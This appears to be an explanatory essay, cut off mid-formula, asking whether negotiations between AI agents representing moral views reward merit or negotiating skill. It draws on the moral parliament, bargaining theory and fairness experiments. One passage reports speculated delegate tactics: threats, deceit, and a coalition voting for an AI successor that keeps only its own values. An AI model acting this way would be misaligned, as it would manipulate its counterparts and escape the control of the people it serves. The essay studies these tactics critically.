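# When AI agents negotiate ethics: does the better moral view win, or the stronger negotiator?

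## What is an AI representative of a moral view, and what is the objection?

An AI representative of a moral view is an AI agent instructed or trained to argue and bargain for that view. The view can be one person's moral opinions or a moral theory such as utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Several proposals would have such representatives argue, make deals and vote, and would take the result as the answer to a moral question or as an instruction to an AI system that has to act on one. The objection is that a view may win because its representative negotiates better, which does not make the view more likely to be right.

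### Why anyone would try this

Anyone who builds an AI system that acts in morally contested cases has to decide which moral outlook it acts on. People do not share a single outlook, and *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) points out that even one person typically takes up more than one moral perspective. The designer could build in her own view, but she may be wrong, and many of the people who have to live with the system will think she is.

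She could instead try to merge the competing views into one ranking of the options. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites well-known limits on this from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many rankings into one. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the standard example. Three views have equal support. One ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the last ranks C above A above B. Two views rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so the majority's ranking is circular and no option comes first.

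Negotiation looks attractive because nobody has to choose a winning view in advance, and the parties can look for an option they can all accept. Dale and Saad end *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* by arguing for this kind of parliamentary approach to AI alignment.

### The moral parliament

The idea began outside AI, as advice for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Her credence in a theory is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that she imagine a parliament, an idea he then developed with Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it, the delegates bargain and vote, and she does what the parliament decides. Bostrom (2009), in the blog post *Moral uncertainty*, called this "a kind of metaphor" and gave the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism. The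 utilitarian delegates would give way on nearly everything in exchange for the issue they care about most, so she might donate part of her income to research on existential risk while otherwise living selfishly.

Newberry and Ord give a more detailed example. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a utilitarianism that counts only human welfare and so permits only the pie, which she would enjoy most. She has 30% credence in a version that also counts pigs, but in effect not clams, and permits only the linguine. She has 10% in a version that counts all animals and permits only the curry. The remaining 20% is in a rule that forbids pork and permits the other two dishes.

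If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she eats the pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. A third rule multiplies each theory's score for an option by her credence in the theory and adds up the results. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, and it probably favours the curry, because the animals stand to lose more than she would lose in enjoyment. But this rule is vulnerable to fanaticism. A theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a human could determine her decisions even if she gave it hardly any credence, because its stakes are so large. Newberry and Ord say this cannot happen in the parliament, because each theory's power is "set solely by its credence".

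Newberry and Ord never say how able these delegates are, but their argument requires the delegates to be equally able. Credence alone can set a theory's power only if ten delegates for one theory can get as much out of a negotiation as ten delegates for any other.

In the dinner case, the outcome can depend on how the delegates negotiate, even when Kira's credences stay the same. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But the curry starts with only 10 of the 100 votes. If its delegates win over everyone who represents the no-pork rule, it has 30, still behind the pie's 40, so they also need delegates from a view on which the curry is impermissible. If the linguine's delegates persuade the no-pork delegates first, the linguine wins with 50.

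This objection is minor when applied to a thought experiment, because the inventor of an imaginary parliament can stipulate anything. Newberry and Ord openly stipulate that their delegates believe each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes, although in fact the option with the most votes wins. This belief makes even small blocs worth bargaining with, but real politicians would eventually notice that it was false. The inventor could also stipulate that all the delegates are equally able. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) does something similar with a prompt instructing a language model to work out what a set of bargainers would conclude if they all had perfect information, unlimited time and unlimited computing power. The prompt removes any difference in resources, though a model that imagines both sides of a bargain may still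 imagine one of them better. When two actual agents negotiate, nobody can stipulate that their abilities or resources are equal.

### An early doubt about clever delegates

People saw the difficulty before language models could negotiate. In 2014, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, tried to turn Bostrom's metaphor into a formal model in a thread called *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. The opening post quotes Bostrom as saying that he wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates but had not fully specified how, and that the model was "far from a complete formal model".

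Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, worried that a delegate could threaten to vote against something important to force concessions from the others. Another commenter replied that threats were one example of a more general problem, which was likely to arise once the delegates had "real intelligence". Delegates running on a superintelligent AI might come up with all sorts of creative moves, and the commenter doubted that these would bring the parliament's decisions any closer to the right answer. The commenter suggested having each delegate follow a fixed algorithm for deciding which deals to accept, or replacing the delegates altogether with an algorithm loosely inspired by parliaments. But the commenter acknowledged that picking the best algorithm requires a score for how good a moral decision is, and that anyone who had that score would already have solved the problem.

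Others in the thread made similar points. One wanted as little persuasion between delegates as possible (no pleading, ingratiation, slanted framing or deceit) and was wary even of deals in which delegates reallocate their computing resources, mainly because all this would make the mathematics less clean. Another described a nastier manoeuvre discussed at two workshops in Boston. If the parliament governs an AI that is about to build its own successor, a coalition of delegates can vote for a successor that keeps only the coalition's values. None of the voting rules that the workshops tried reliably prevented this.

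The commenters established that the parliament's appeal depends on delegates being fairly restrained when they bargain, and that nothing in the model makes them so. But they were reasoning about hypothetical delegates, so their arguments are not evidence of how real agents behave.

### From thought experiment to software

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, proposed building the parliament out of language models. One delegate would represent deontology, the view that some acts, such as lying or killing, are wrong whatever good they do. Another would represent utilitarianism, and a third virtue ethics, the view that we should act as a person of good character would. The delegates would debate a contested question and then vote.

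The mechanism that Ouwerx and colleagues go on to specify looks more like a relay of editors. Each delegate consists of three models. A generator writes an answer that fits the delegate's theory. A modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers, one after another, until every answer has passed through every other delegate. An evaluator then gives each finished answer a score between 0 and 1 for its fit with the theory. If $w_j$ is the credence in theory $j$, and $s_j(A_i)$ is the score that theory $j$'s evaluator gives to answer $A_i$, then the total for that answer is

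$$S(A_i) = \sum_j w_j \, s_j(A_i)$$

and the answer with the highest total wins. There is no open debate here and, strictly, no vote. In fact the final step resembles the rule that the parliament was supposed to improve on: Newberry and Ord describe maximising expected choiceworthiness as a parliament in which delegates score every option and may not bargain.

Negotiating skill can still affect the result. In Ouwerx and colleagues' worked example, twenty people are stranded on an island with little food. The deontologist's answer begins as equal shares for everyone. The utilitarian modifier replaces equal shares with shares in proportion to stated caloric needs, and the virtue ethicist then adds only that the survivors should not lie about their needs. The proposed training rewards this ability to change the answer. A modifier earns reward for keeping an answer close to its own theory, for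 raising the total score, and for winning, though it gets the bonus for winning only if the answer still fits its own theory well enough. A modifier that does all this well is, in effect, a good negotiator, and nothing in the design makes the three modifiers equally good at it. Ouwerx and colleagues notice one abuse, in which a modifier keeps the previous answer only to call it immoral and puts its favoured answer in its place, but they leave open how to stop it.

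The way evaluators score answers can also affect which answer wins. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and each has an evaluator that scores the same two answers. One evaluator gives them 1 and 0, and the other, more cautiously, gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The first answer wins by an average of 0.7 to 0.3 because one evaluator used the whole scale.

The paper's experiment cannot show how much any of this matters, because it tested only the evaluators and never had a modifier rewrite anything. Ouwerx and colleagues gave three 2023 chatbots (Claude, Bard and ChatGPT) 40 questions and answers with human scores for each theory, then asked them to score 20 more. The summed squared errors were 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78, against 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6 when each chatbot gave a single score for all three theories. But the chatbots in the comparison were given no examples, and one number cannot match three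 different targets, so an improvement was almost guaranteed.

In a later paper, *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two agents negotiate directly over several rounds about how a hospital with too few resources should treat its emergency patients. One agent consults reference documents on an ethical framework. The other has no such guidance or, in a harsher version, is deliberately given a bias.

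### Representing a theory and representing a person

Ouwerx and colleagues suggest that the same kind of delegate could represent investors, customers and executives, or countries negotiating a treaty. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) traces proposals for software that takes part in politics on a citizen's behalf back to the 2000s. One of them, César Hidalgo's "augmented democracy" of 2019, would pair every citizen with a digital twin.

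A person can, at least in principle, check whether an agent represents her faithfully. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) run a public platform where people's agents write and rank consensus statements. In *HABERMOLT*, they cite Jarrett and colleagues' (2025) standard that a faithful agent brings about the same collective outcome the person would have reached by taking part herself. A moral theory has no such person behind it, so moral philosophers must judge whether an agent has represented deontology well, and they will disagree. Representing people raises a separate problem of authority. Low and Duys (2026) concede in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that learning what someone would prefer falls well short of having a mandate to act for her.

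The difference matters for the objection because inequality has a different source in each case. A designer who runs delegates for several theories can give them all the same model and budget, but they may still be unequal. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* cites work from 2024 in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings during a debate, so a view that conflicts with those leanings may be argued less forcefully. When the clients are people or firms, nobody ensures that their agents run on equal models, and those who can pay for a stronger agent have good reason to do so.

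### Arguing, trading and voting

A negotiation can involve arguing, trading or voting, and skill has a different effect in each. Arguing means offering reasons that might change what somebody believes. Trading means offering one concession in return for another, as when two sides swap votes on different issues or accept a compromise they both prefer to a fight. A trade can go through without anyone changing their mind. Voting means registering a choice that is then counted according to a rule.

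Delegates in the moral parliament almost entirely trade and vote. Newberry and Ord let them swap votes between motions, propose new options, and agree on compromises. Arguing about fundamentals achieves little there, since a utilitarian delegate who came to believe in deontology would no longer represent utilitarianism. Delegates can still be persuaded on matters of fact. A utilitarian who becomes convinced that a policy will cause more suffering than she thought can change her vote and remain a utilitarian. Argument can also persuade an outside judge, or real people, who are allowed to change their minds. So being persuasive helps a representative wherever beliefs are open to change, and being good at concessions and bluffing helps wherever deals are possible. Voting leaves the least room for skill, though a delegate can still gain by misreporting its preferences, as the evaluator with the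 wide scale did.

### The objection, step by step

The argument needs two more terms. A capability gap is a difference between representatives in model strength, persuasiveness, usable context (how much text a model can work with at once), compute or training. The merit of a moral view is what it has in its favour apart from who represents it, whether that means the strength of its reasons, the credence it deserves or the fair claims of the people who hold it. The objection then runs:

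1. *Skill Matters.* With the views, their credences and the rules held fixed, the outcome of a negotiation depends on how skilful the representatives are.
2. *Independence.* How skilful a view's representative is does not depend on the merit of the view.
3. So the outcome can change while the merit of every view stays the same. (From 1 and 2.)
4. *Merit Only.* A procedure for settling moral questions should not change its answer when nothing about the merits has changed.
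5. So negotiation between AI representatives with a capability gap is a bad way to settle moral questions.

To see why 3 follows, suppose the representatives of two views swap models. By Independence, nothing about the views prevents this. By Skill Matters, the swap may change the result, even though nobody has learned anything about ethics. The argument does not require that the stronger negotiator always wins, or that merit has no influence.

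Skill Matters is the premise that evidence can test most directly. Bargaining theory predicts how a difference in skill changes the terms of an agreement, and *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) already applies that theory to the parliament. Experiments can show whether stronger AI agents win better terms, what decides which model gives way in a moral argument, and which advantages matter most. The size of the effect also matters, because a skill gap that changes one verdict in a thousand is a poor reason to abandon a procedure. The proposed remedies accept the premise for negotiation as it stands and try to make it false for an improved version. Some would make the representatives equally skilled, for instance through the kind of training by negotiation that *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) develops, and others would change the rules so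 that skill has less effect on the terms.

An optimist should challenge the claim that a representative's skill is independent of its view's merit. Better views may be easier to defend, so that a capable representative of a bad view runs out of things to say. Experiments can at least begin to test whether the better moral argument wins despite a skilled opponent. But the optimist needs more than a mild tendency for good views to have good advocates, because Step 3 requires only that the worse view can sometimes have the more skilled representative.

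Merit Only is a moral claim, and no experiment will settle it. Szabo and Modgil argue that how far to rely on a theory depends on the situation, since consequentialism assumes that an agent can predict the effects of its acts, and often it cannot. The merits that stay fixed therefore have to be the merits in the case at hand. Taken strictly, the premise also implies that tossing a coin to break a tie is wrong, though hardly anyone objects to that. But a coin favours no side in the long run, while a capability gap can repeatedly favour the same side. A more serious challenge comes from people who see morality as a kind of bargain, and who may not accept that bargaining power is always irrelevant.

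## Should bargaining power ever decide a moral question?

The objection assumes that a view's merit is different from its representative's bargaining power, and that merit should prevail. Bargaining power is whatever lets one side get better terms. It includes patience, a good fallback (what a side gets without an agreement), and negotiating skill, which is how much an agent gains for its side from a given position and given arguments. Philosophers who give bargaining power a place in ethics have mostly meant fallbacks, so even if they are right, their case may not extend to skill.

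### What merit means depends on what the negotiation is for

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks how an AI system should decide when the people it affects disagree about morality. She begins with easier disagreements. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about which is true. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no fact about which holiday is better, so they need a fair compromise. But suppose Emma thinks she and Fred must give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such obligation. Both would like to go on holiday, but only if it is permissible. It is not obvious whether to treat their opinions as evidence or as claims to be balanced.

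Robinson sorts the proposals in the literature into moral, compromise and epistemic solutions. A moral solution applies a moral theory or a set of principles, largely regardless of who believes what. A compromise solution combines the parties' views through a fair method, such as a vote. An epistemic solution treats those views as evidence about what is right. AI representatives have little to do in a moral solution, because the principles already settle the matter, but they could be useful in the other two. A negotiation might therefore aim to reach a compromise, to find the moral truth, or to decide how to act before anyone has found it, and merit means something different for each purpose.

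Suppose Emma and Fred want to find out whether they have this obligation. The merit of each view is then the strength of the reasons for it. If Fred's representative wins because Emma's forgot an important consideration, Emma and Fred have learned nothing about whether they have the obligation.

Suppose instead that they are still unsure and have to book the holiday or give the money away by Friday. A view's merit is now the credence it deserves. In Robinson's version of the case, an AI system gives each view a probability of 0.5. Failing to meet a real obligation would be very bad, while giving the money away unnecessarily would be only mildly bad, so a system that maximises expected choiceworthiness might tell them to donate. Reasons still matter because they determine how much credence each view deserves, but how much is at stake on each view matters too.

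Or suppose Emma and Fred have given up trying to convince each other and just want terms both can accept. The merit of each side's case then depends on its legitimate claims. If half the money belongs to each of them, a cheaper holiday and a smaller donation might be fair, whoever is right about charity. Robinson observes that AI researchers currently favour compromise, probably in part because they often treat moral disagreement as a clash of preferences.

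Driving a harder bargain doesn't make a representative's view better in any of these cases. The problem is that some representatives are more skilled than others. Merit can only count if they all have some skill, because a view will have less influence than it deserves if its representative overlooks the best argument for it.

Fallbacks and stakes are harder to separate from merit. The trade Bostrom imagined between egoist and utilitarian delegates seems a sensible response to what each has at stake. But a bargain can also respond to stakes in ways that seem much less sensible.

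### The pianist and the trumpeter

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite's 1954 inaugural lecture at Cambridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, he argued that many questions about distributive justice have the same structure as the bargaining problem, which the mathematician John Nash had analysed a few years earlier.

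In the published lecture *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) considers how two neighbours should divide their playing time when their music disturbs each other. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. The Spectator's reviewer (1955), who swaps their instruments, explains that both men have the same single free hour each day and that any sound louder than conversation carries through the house.

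Each man most wants to play alone, and his second choice is to hear the other play alone. Luke prefers silence to both of them playing at once, while Matthew prefers the reverse.

Braithwaite's method needs numbers for how much each man values each outcome, and a common unit for comparing them. The numbers below fit the preferences just described and reproduce the division that Braithwaite recommends.

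| What happens in the evening | Value to Luke | Value to Matthew | Luke's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 7 | 2.4 | +4.6 |
| Matthew plays alone | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 0.8 | +1.2 |
| Both play | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

Suppes (1958), in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains the procedure, which builds on work by Howard Raiffa. The arbitrator first imagines the men in open conflict, each trying to maximize his lead over the other. Luke should then play whether or not Matthew does. If Matthew plays, Luke trails by 0.6 instead of 4, and if Matthew does not, Luke leads by 4.6 instead of 1.2. Matthew should play too, for the same sort of reason, so both men play and Matthew ends up 0.6 ahead.

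The arbitrator then keeps Matthew's lead at 0.6 and looks for the arrangement that makes both men as well off as possible, which is to take turns playing alone. If Luke plays on a fraction $t$ of the evenings, then

$$4.6\,t - 4\,(1 - t) = -0.6, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{17}{43}$$

Out of every 43 evenings, Luke plays on 17 and Matthew on 26. Compared with both playing at the same time, this raises Luke's average value from 1 to about 5.2 and Matthew's from 1.6 to about 5.8.

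Matthew gets more evenings largely because the din bothers him less. If we swap the values he gives to silence and to the din, and change nothing else, the same method gives Luke 21 evenings and Matthew 22. So four of Matthew's evenings depend on how he feels about two outcomes that never happen under the agreement.

Suppes doubted Braithwaite's common unit, which rests on the assumption that each man gains equally from a certain change of strategy. Braithwaite defends this assumption almost entirely with geometry, and Suppes did not think that would do much to persuade the two bachelors, or anyone else in arbitration. A different unit would change the exact split.

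### Rawls against threat advantage

The political philosopher John Rawls made a deeper objection, that Matthew gets his extra evenings from a threat advantage, because Luke suffers more if talks break down. Rawls changed the example so that Matthew is a jazz drummer, Luke is a violinist, and Matthew does not care whether Luke plays at the same time. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to drum whenever and as often as he likes. Rawls accepted that game theory might describe how rational egoists would settle the matter, but he denied that this makes the settlement fair.

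Rawls kept this view. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes his later statement that the conditions for a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time". Rawls lists political power, wealth and native endowments among the things that cannot be the basis of political justice. A stronger AI representative seems to belong on the same list, particularly if a client has it because she could pay for it.

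Rawls's argument is about agreements on the principles that regulate a society's basic institutions. It does not imply that haggling well over a used car is unfair when the surrounding institutions are just. So it applies more strongly to AI representatives that choose the principles on which powerful AI systems will act than to ones that schedule a music room.

Rawls's own solution is to have people choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, where they do not know their social status, wealth, health or intelligence (Le Pargneux, 2025, *Contractualist Moral Cognition*). Someone who does not know whether she is the pianist or the trumpeter cannot make a threat or rely on having the better agent. But this removes most of the need for negotiation, because if nobody knows anything that sets them apart, one person can work out the answer for everyone. Robinson classes Rawls's method as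 a moral solution for the related reason that its result may have nothing to do with what the people in the dispute actually believe. She adds that people can disagree about whether it is the right method, so some disagreement is likely to remain.

Braithwaite's defenders could reply that a division is useless if Matthew rejects it and goes on playing his trumpet. Robinson counts acceptance as a good reason for preferring one solution to another, since it can prevent open conflict. So an arbitrator who wants a lasting agreement should know each side's fallback. But this shows only that giving Matthew more evenings may be prudent, not that he has a better claim to them.

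The reply is weaker still when the parties are moral theories that one person is weighing, because a theory cannot leave the negotiation. Suppose Luke and Matthew stand for two theories in which someone has equal credence. Braithwaite's method would follow one theory in 26 of 43 decisions, largely because deadlock is less bad by that theory's standards, which is no reason to think the theory is true.

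### Gauthier and the hired agent

David Gauthier took the opposite side in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He held that moral principles are the terms on which rational people would agree to deal with each other for their own advantage. In a line that Le Pargneux quotes, Gauthier writes that "morality requires a context of mutual benefit". He also tried to show that keeping such agreements is rational, because people who are disposed to cooperate with other cooperators get opportunities that others miss.

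If moral principles are whatever rational bargainers would agree to, we cannot first work out which principles have more merit and then check whether the bargain selected them. This seriously challenges the premise that a procedure should respond only to merit.

Gauthier did not mean that any deal will do, though. His original theory has a precise rule, minimax relative concession. Let $u^{*}$ be the best result that a party could hope for, $d$ its fallback, and $u$ what it gets from the agreement. Its relative concession is

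$$c = \frac{u^{*} - u}{u^{*} - d}$$

A party that gets everything it hoped for concedes 0, and a party that gets no more than its fallback concedes 1. Rational bargainers choose the agreement that makes the largest concession as small as possible. For the two musicians, this means equal concessions.

The answer depends on the fallback. With the numbers in the table, Luke should play on about 36% of the evenings if the fallback is both men playing, and on about 44% if it is silence. So Gauthier has to say which fallbacks count, and he does so with a condition adapted from John Locke. People may not bargain with what they gained by making others worse off. A slave owner, for instance, cannot demand compensation for freeing the people he enslaved, because he had no right to that starting position. Noise that Matthew makes only to pressure Luke would presumably not count either.

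Gauthier also assumes that the bargainers are equally rational, so none of them can expect another to make a concession that he would refuse in the same position. No one outwits anyone else, and the formula has no term for skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories of this type need information only about the parties' payoffs and require the result to stay the same however the parties are labeled.

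By Gauthier's own standard, rational people would not agree to terms that favor one of them only because she hired a better agent. Suppose two people have the same hopes and the same fallback, but one has a much better AI representative, which gets her more than half of the surplus (what an agreement gives the parties together beyond their fallbacks). Their relative concessions are then unequal, although the two people don't differ in anything his rule takes into account.

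Under Gauthier's theory, honestly earning the money for a good agent does not entitle a person to better terms from the same fallback. His best defence of the hired agent would be that it resembles a talent, since he does not ask people to give up their talents before they bargain. But talents affect his bargain through what a person can do for herself and what she can contribute to the joint project. His assumption of equal rationality rules out a talent for getting others to concede more. Money can improve her fallback, and Gauthier would count that improvement if she got the money without worsening anyone's position.

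Gauthier could welcome negotiating skill that enlarges the surplus, but he has to exclude skill at taking a bigger share of it. Suppose Matthew's agent suggests soundproofing the wall, which lets both men play every evening. This is better for Luke too, even though his own agent did not think of it.

People who follow Gauthier also have their own reason to worry about real negotiations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which two parties each get 1 without a deal, and the obvious deal gives each 2. If only one party can make an offer, and the other can only accept or refuse, the first can claim 2.99999 and leave the other 1.00001. The encyclopedia argues that a theory of morality as a hypothetical bargain is implausible unless someone can describe a negotiation that would reach that bargain. A negotiation between unequal agents will often fail to reach it.

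### When people think a stronger position is fair

Psychologists recently tested whether ordinary moral judgement is closer to Rawls or to Gauthier, and found that it depends on whether the parties have to agree. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) asked people with no stake in the outcome for the morally best way to split a fixed amount between two parties, one better placed than the other. In Study 1, the parties were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation. In Study 2, they could trade with a third party instead. The preprint, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports 887 participants in total.

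In both studies, people's judgements overwhelmingly favoured the party with the advantage, and standard bargaining models predicted the splits precisely. But Roberts-Gaal and colleagues also tried a closely matched case in which the money was a donation, so bargaining position was irrelevant. People then favoured equality or redistribution to the worse-off party. *Hard bargains and even splits* reports the same reversal among 6,304 participants in nine countries.

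*Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, an earlier paper by Le Pargneux and Cushman with a different design, reports five preregistered experiments with 3,025 participants in the United States. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has more to lose, so he has less bargaining power. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to go down, and only the order of the names in the question changed. Across the stories, participants found such a request less appropriate when the party with less bargaining power made it. They also judged that party more strictly for refusing to do the unpleasant job. The size of the difference in power did not seem to matter.

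These results support Gauthier's idea that people treat bargaining position as morally relevant, at least where a deal needs both sides' consent. But they are evidence about what people think is fair, and people can be wrong. Le Pargneux and Cushman themselves connect the pattern to how unfair norms emerge and persist. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian models* that self-interested bargaining alone cannot explain how people judge unequal interactions, and that an adequate account must also include principles of fairness.

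Results from other experiments are more mixed. In *From ideals to deals* (2017), impartial arbitrators divided 12 euros between a rich and a poor participant. Most often they gave each 6 euros, or gave the poor one 9, which made their total payoffs equal. When the rich participants negotiated for themselves, they showed surprisingly little concern for the poor participants. The arbitrators did not need anyone's agreement, so their choices fit what Roberts-Gaal and colleagues found for donations.

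How someone gained a bargaining advantage can matter too. In *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions* (2022), some participants could only respond to offers and had poor alternatives if they refused. They accepted bad terms, but most of them still thought an equal split was fair. Their views of fairness shifted against their own interests only when the alternatives had been awarded on merit.

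In all of these experiments, the advantage came from a person's role, stakes, wealth or outside options. None gave two people equal positions but unequal negotiators, the case that matters most here. If people care how an advantage arose, they may not tolerate one from a better AI model as they do one from a good outside option, particularly if the other side could not afford that model.

### When representatives argue instead of trade

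Braithwaite, Rawls and Gauthier all discuss the terms of a deal. AI representatives might instead try to convince each other, or an audience, of what is right. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set a demanding standard for this. He holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion where people are swayed only by the better argument, so winning through a threat or a trick does not justify a norm. Anyone able to speak may take part in such a discussion, question any claim and introduce their own, and nobody may use pressure to stop them.

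Habermas allows bargaining when the parties' interests conflict and no norm serves all of them, but only under fair conditions, where each side has roughly equal power to influence the other. On his view, a capability gap between the representatives is therefore a defect whether they are arguing or bargaining.

His standard is hard to meet because listeners cannot judge an argument separately from how someone presents it. The political scientist Lynn Sanders made this criticism in her 1997 article "Against Deliberation". She pointed to research on American juries, in which men and people of higher status tended to speak more and have more influence, even though every juror was formally allowed to speak. Sanders concluded that calls for reasoned deliberation can favour people who already know how to sound reasonable. She wanted more room for testimony, in which people describe their own experience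 without having to present it as an argument for a common position.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young reached a similar conclusion in 1996. She argued that deliberation, as its defenders usually described it, rewards a calm, general and assertive way of speaking that many people never learned. She wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to count as well. Defenders of Habermas can correctly reply that his standard already condemns such inequalities, since a juror who defers to status is not responding to the better argument. But that reply does not help the jury tell which argument is better.

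AI representatives might remove some of the inequality that worried Sanders and Young, who were writing about people. An agent could turn a halting complaint into a well-organised case. But if another client has a better agent, the advantage comes from the software instead of the person's eloquence. An agent may also lose part of the value of a person's testimony by turning it into a standard argument, because testimony lets others hear what an experience was like for her.

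Deliberation also rarely ends a disagreement by itself. Robinson treats it as a useful first step that can produce some agreement and leave people better informed, but she argues that another method must then handle whatever disagreement remains. If one side gained support because its agent was more fluent, it keeps that support in the vote or bargain that follows.

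## How does a difference in skill change the result of a bargain?

Economists have a formula for the terms that two rational parties should reach, and they often add a single number to it to represent an advantage in negotiating. John Nash's original formula has no such number because he assumed that the parties were equally skilled.

### Nash's bargaining problem

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considers two people who could both gain by cooperating in any of several ways. Each possible agreement has a utility for each person, a number that measures how much that person values it. Nash assumes that both people are highly rational, that each knows exactly what the other wants, and that they are "equal in bargaining skill". He also assumes that neither can affect the other without the other's consent, which rules out threats.

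He then lists conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other available agreement should be better for both people. If some options that they would not have chosen disappear, their choice should stay the same. If the situation looks identical from both sides, they should gain equally, which economists call symmetry. And the units in which we measure either person's utility should make no difference. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the utilities of an agreement, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the fallbacks, only one rule meets all these conditions. It selects the agreement that maximises

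$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$$

In Nash's own example, two people swap goods without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under the rule, Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. If Bill also kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would fall to 56. The gains of 12 and 5 don't show that Bill did better than Jack, because their utilities are on separate scales.

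Nash's proof relies on symmetry at one step. He starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains, and chooses units so that each party gains exactly 1 from it. No other available agreement can then give them a total above 2, because some lottery between the two agreements would have a product above 1. He then adds imaginary agreements to make the set symmetric, still with no total above 2. The parties must gain equally in this larger set, which only the symmetry assumption requires, so they choose the agreement that gives each of them 1. Removing the imaginary agreements doesn't change their choice, so they choose the same agreement in the original problem.

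### Nash changes his mind about skill

In 1950 Nash wrote that the symmetry condition expresses equal bargaining skill. He called this a mistake in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended his theory to cases where the parties can threaten each other. He now took the condition to mean that the mathematical description already includes every relevant difference between the players. Bargaining ability, he thought, suggests a talent for fooling people. Hagglers try to mislead each other about what they want, which is pointless if each already knows what the other wants.

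On Nash's later view, ideally rational and fully informed bargainers cannot differ in skill. But AI representatives usually have to guess what the other side would accept, which leaves plenty of room for skill to affect the result. *Two-Person Bargaining*, an experimental test of Nash's conditions, describes symmetry as a requirement of fairness that is hard to dispute in the abstract but often difficult to demonstrate in actual bargaining, where people differ in ability and initial power.

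### Giving one side more weight

Economists who drop symmetry but keep the other conditions get the weighted Nash solution. It selects the agreement that maximises

$$(u_1 - d_1)^{w_1}\,(u_2 - d_2)^{w_2}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the parties' weights. If the parties are dividing a fixed sum and value every unit of it equally, each gets its fallback plus a share of the surplus in proportion to its weight.

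Suppose Jack hires an agent who doubles his weight in the bargain. With Nash's numbers, Bill still hands over the same four things and Jack still gives up the pen and the toy, but they now toss a coin for the knife. Bill's average gain falls from 12 to 9 and Jack's rises from 5 to 6, although neither has changed how much he values any item.

A party can have a large weight without being a skilled negotiator. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1. Each refusal delays the deal by a round. Let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be what one unit in the next round is worth to each party now, so that a more patient party has a higher $\delta$. Let $x$ be what A keeps when she proposes, and $y$ what B keeps when he does. B will refuse anything worth less to him than waiting for his own turn, so A offers him exactly $\delta_B\,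 y$. The same reasoning applies to B's offers, so

$$x = 1 - \delta_B\, y, \qquad y = 1 - \delta_A\, x, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad x = \frac{1 - \delta_B}{1 - \delta_A \delta_B}$$

If $\delta_A$ is 0.9 and $\delta_B$ is 0.95, A gets about 34% when she makes the first offer and 31% when B does. As the parties exchange offers more quickly, the advantage of going first disappears and A's share approaches about 33%. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that models of this kind lead to the Nash solution when the pressure to settle becomes very small. When the parties differ only in patience, they reach the weighted Nash solution, which gives more weight to the more patient party.

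Both parties in Rubinstein's model reason perfectly, so B's larger share doesn't come from reasoning better. Two identical AI agents could also reach an unequal split if one client has to sign by Friday and the other can wait until spring.

Caution can also reduce a negotiator's share. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), two players each choose how tough to be, and being tougher increases the risk that the talks collapse. Evenly matched players split the surplus equally, while a player who is more averse to risk gets less. An uneven split alone therefore doesn't show whether the side that got more had a better negotiator, more time or a greater tolerance for risk.

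### When moral theories are the bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the weighted solution to make the moral parliament precise. The bargainers are the theories in which a person has some credence, the utilities are how good each option is by each theory's standards, and the weights are her credences $p_i$:

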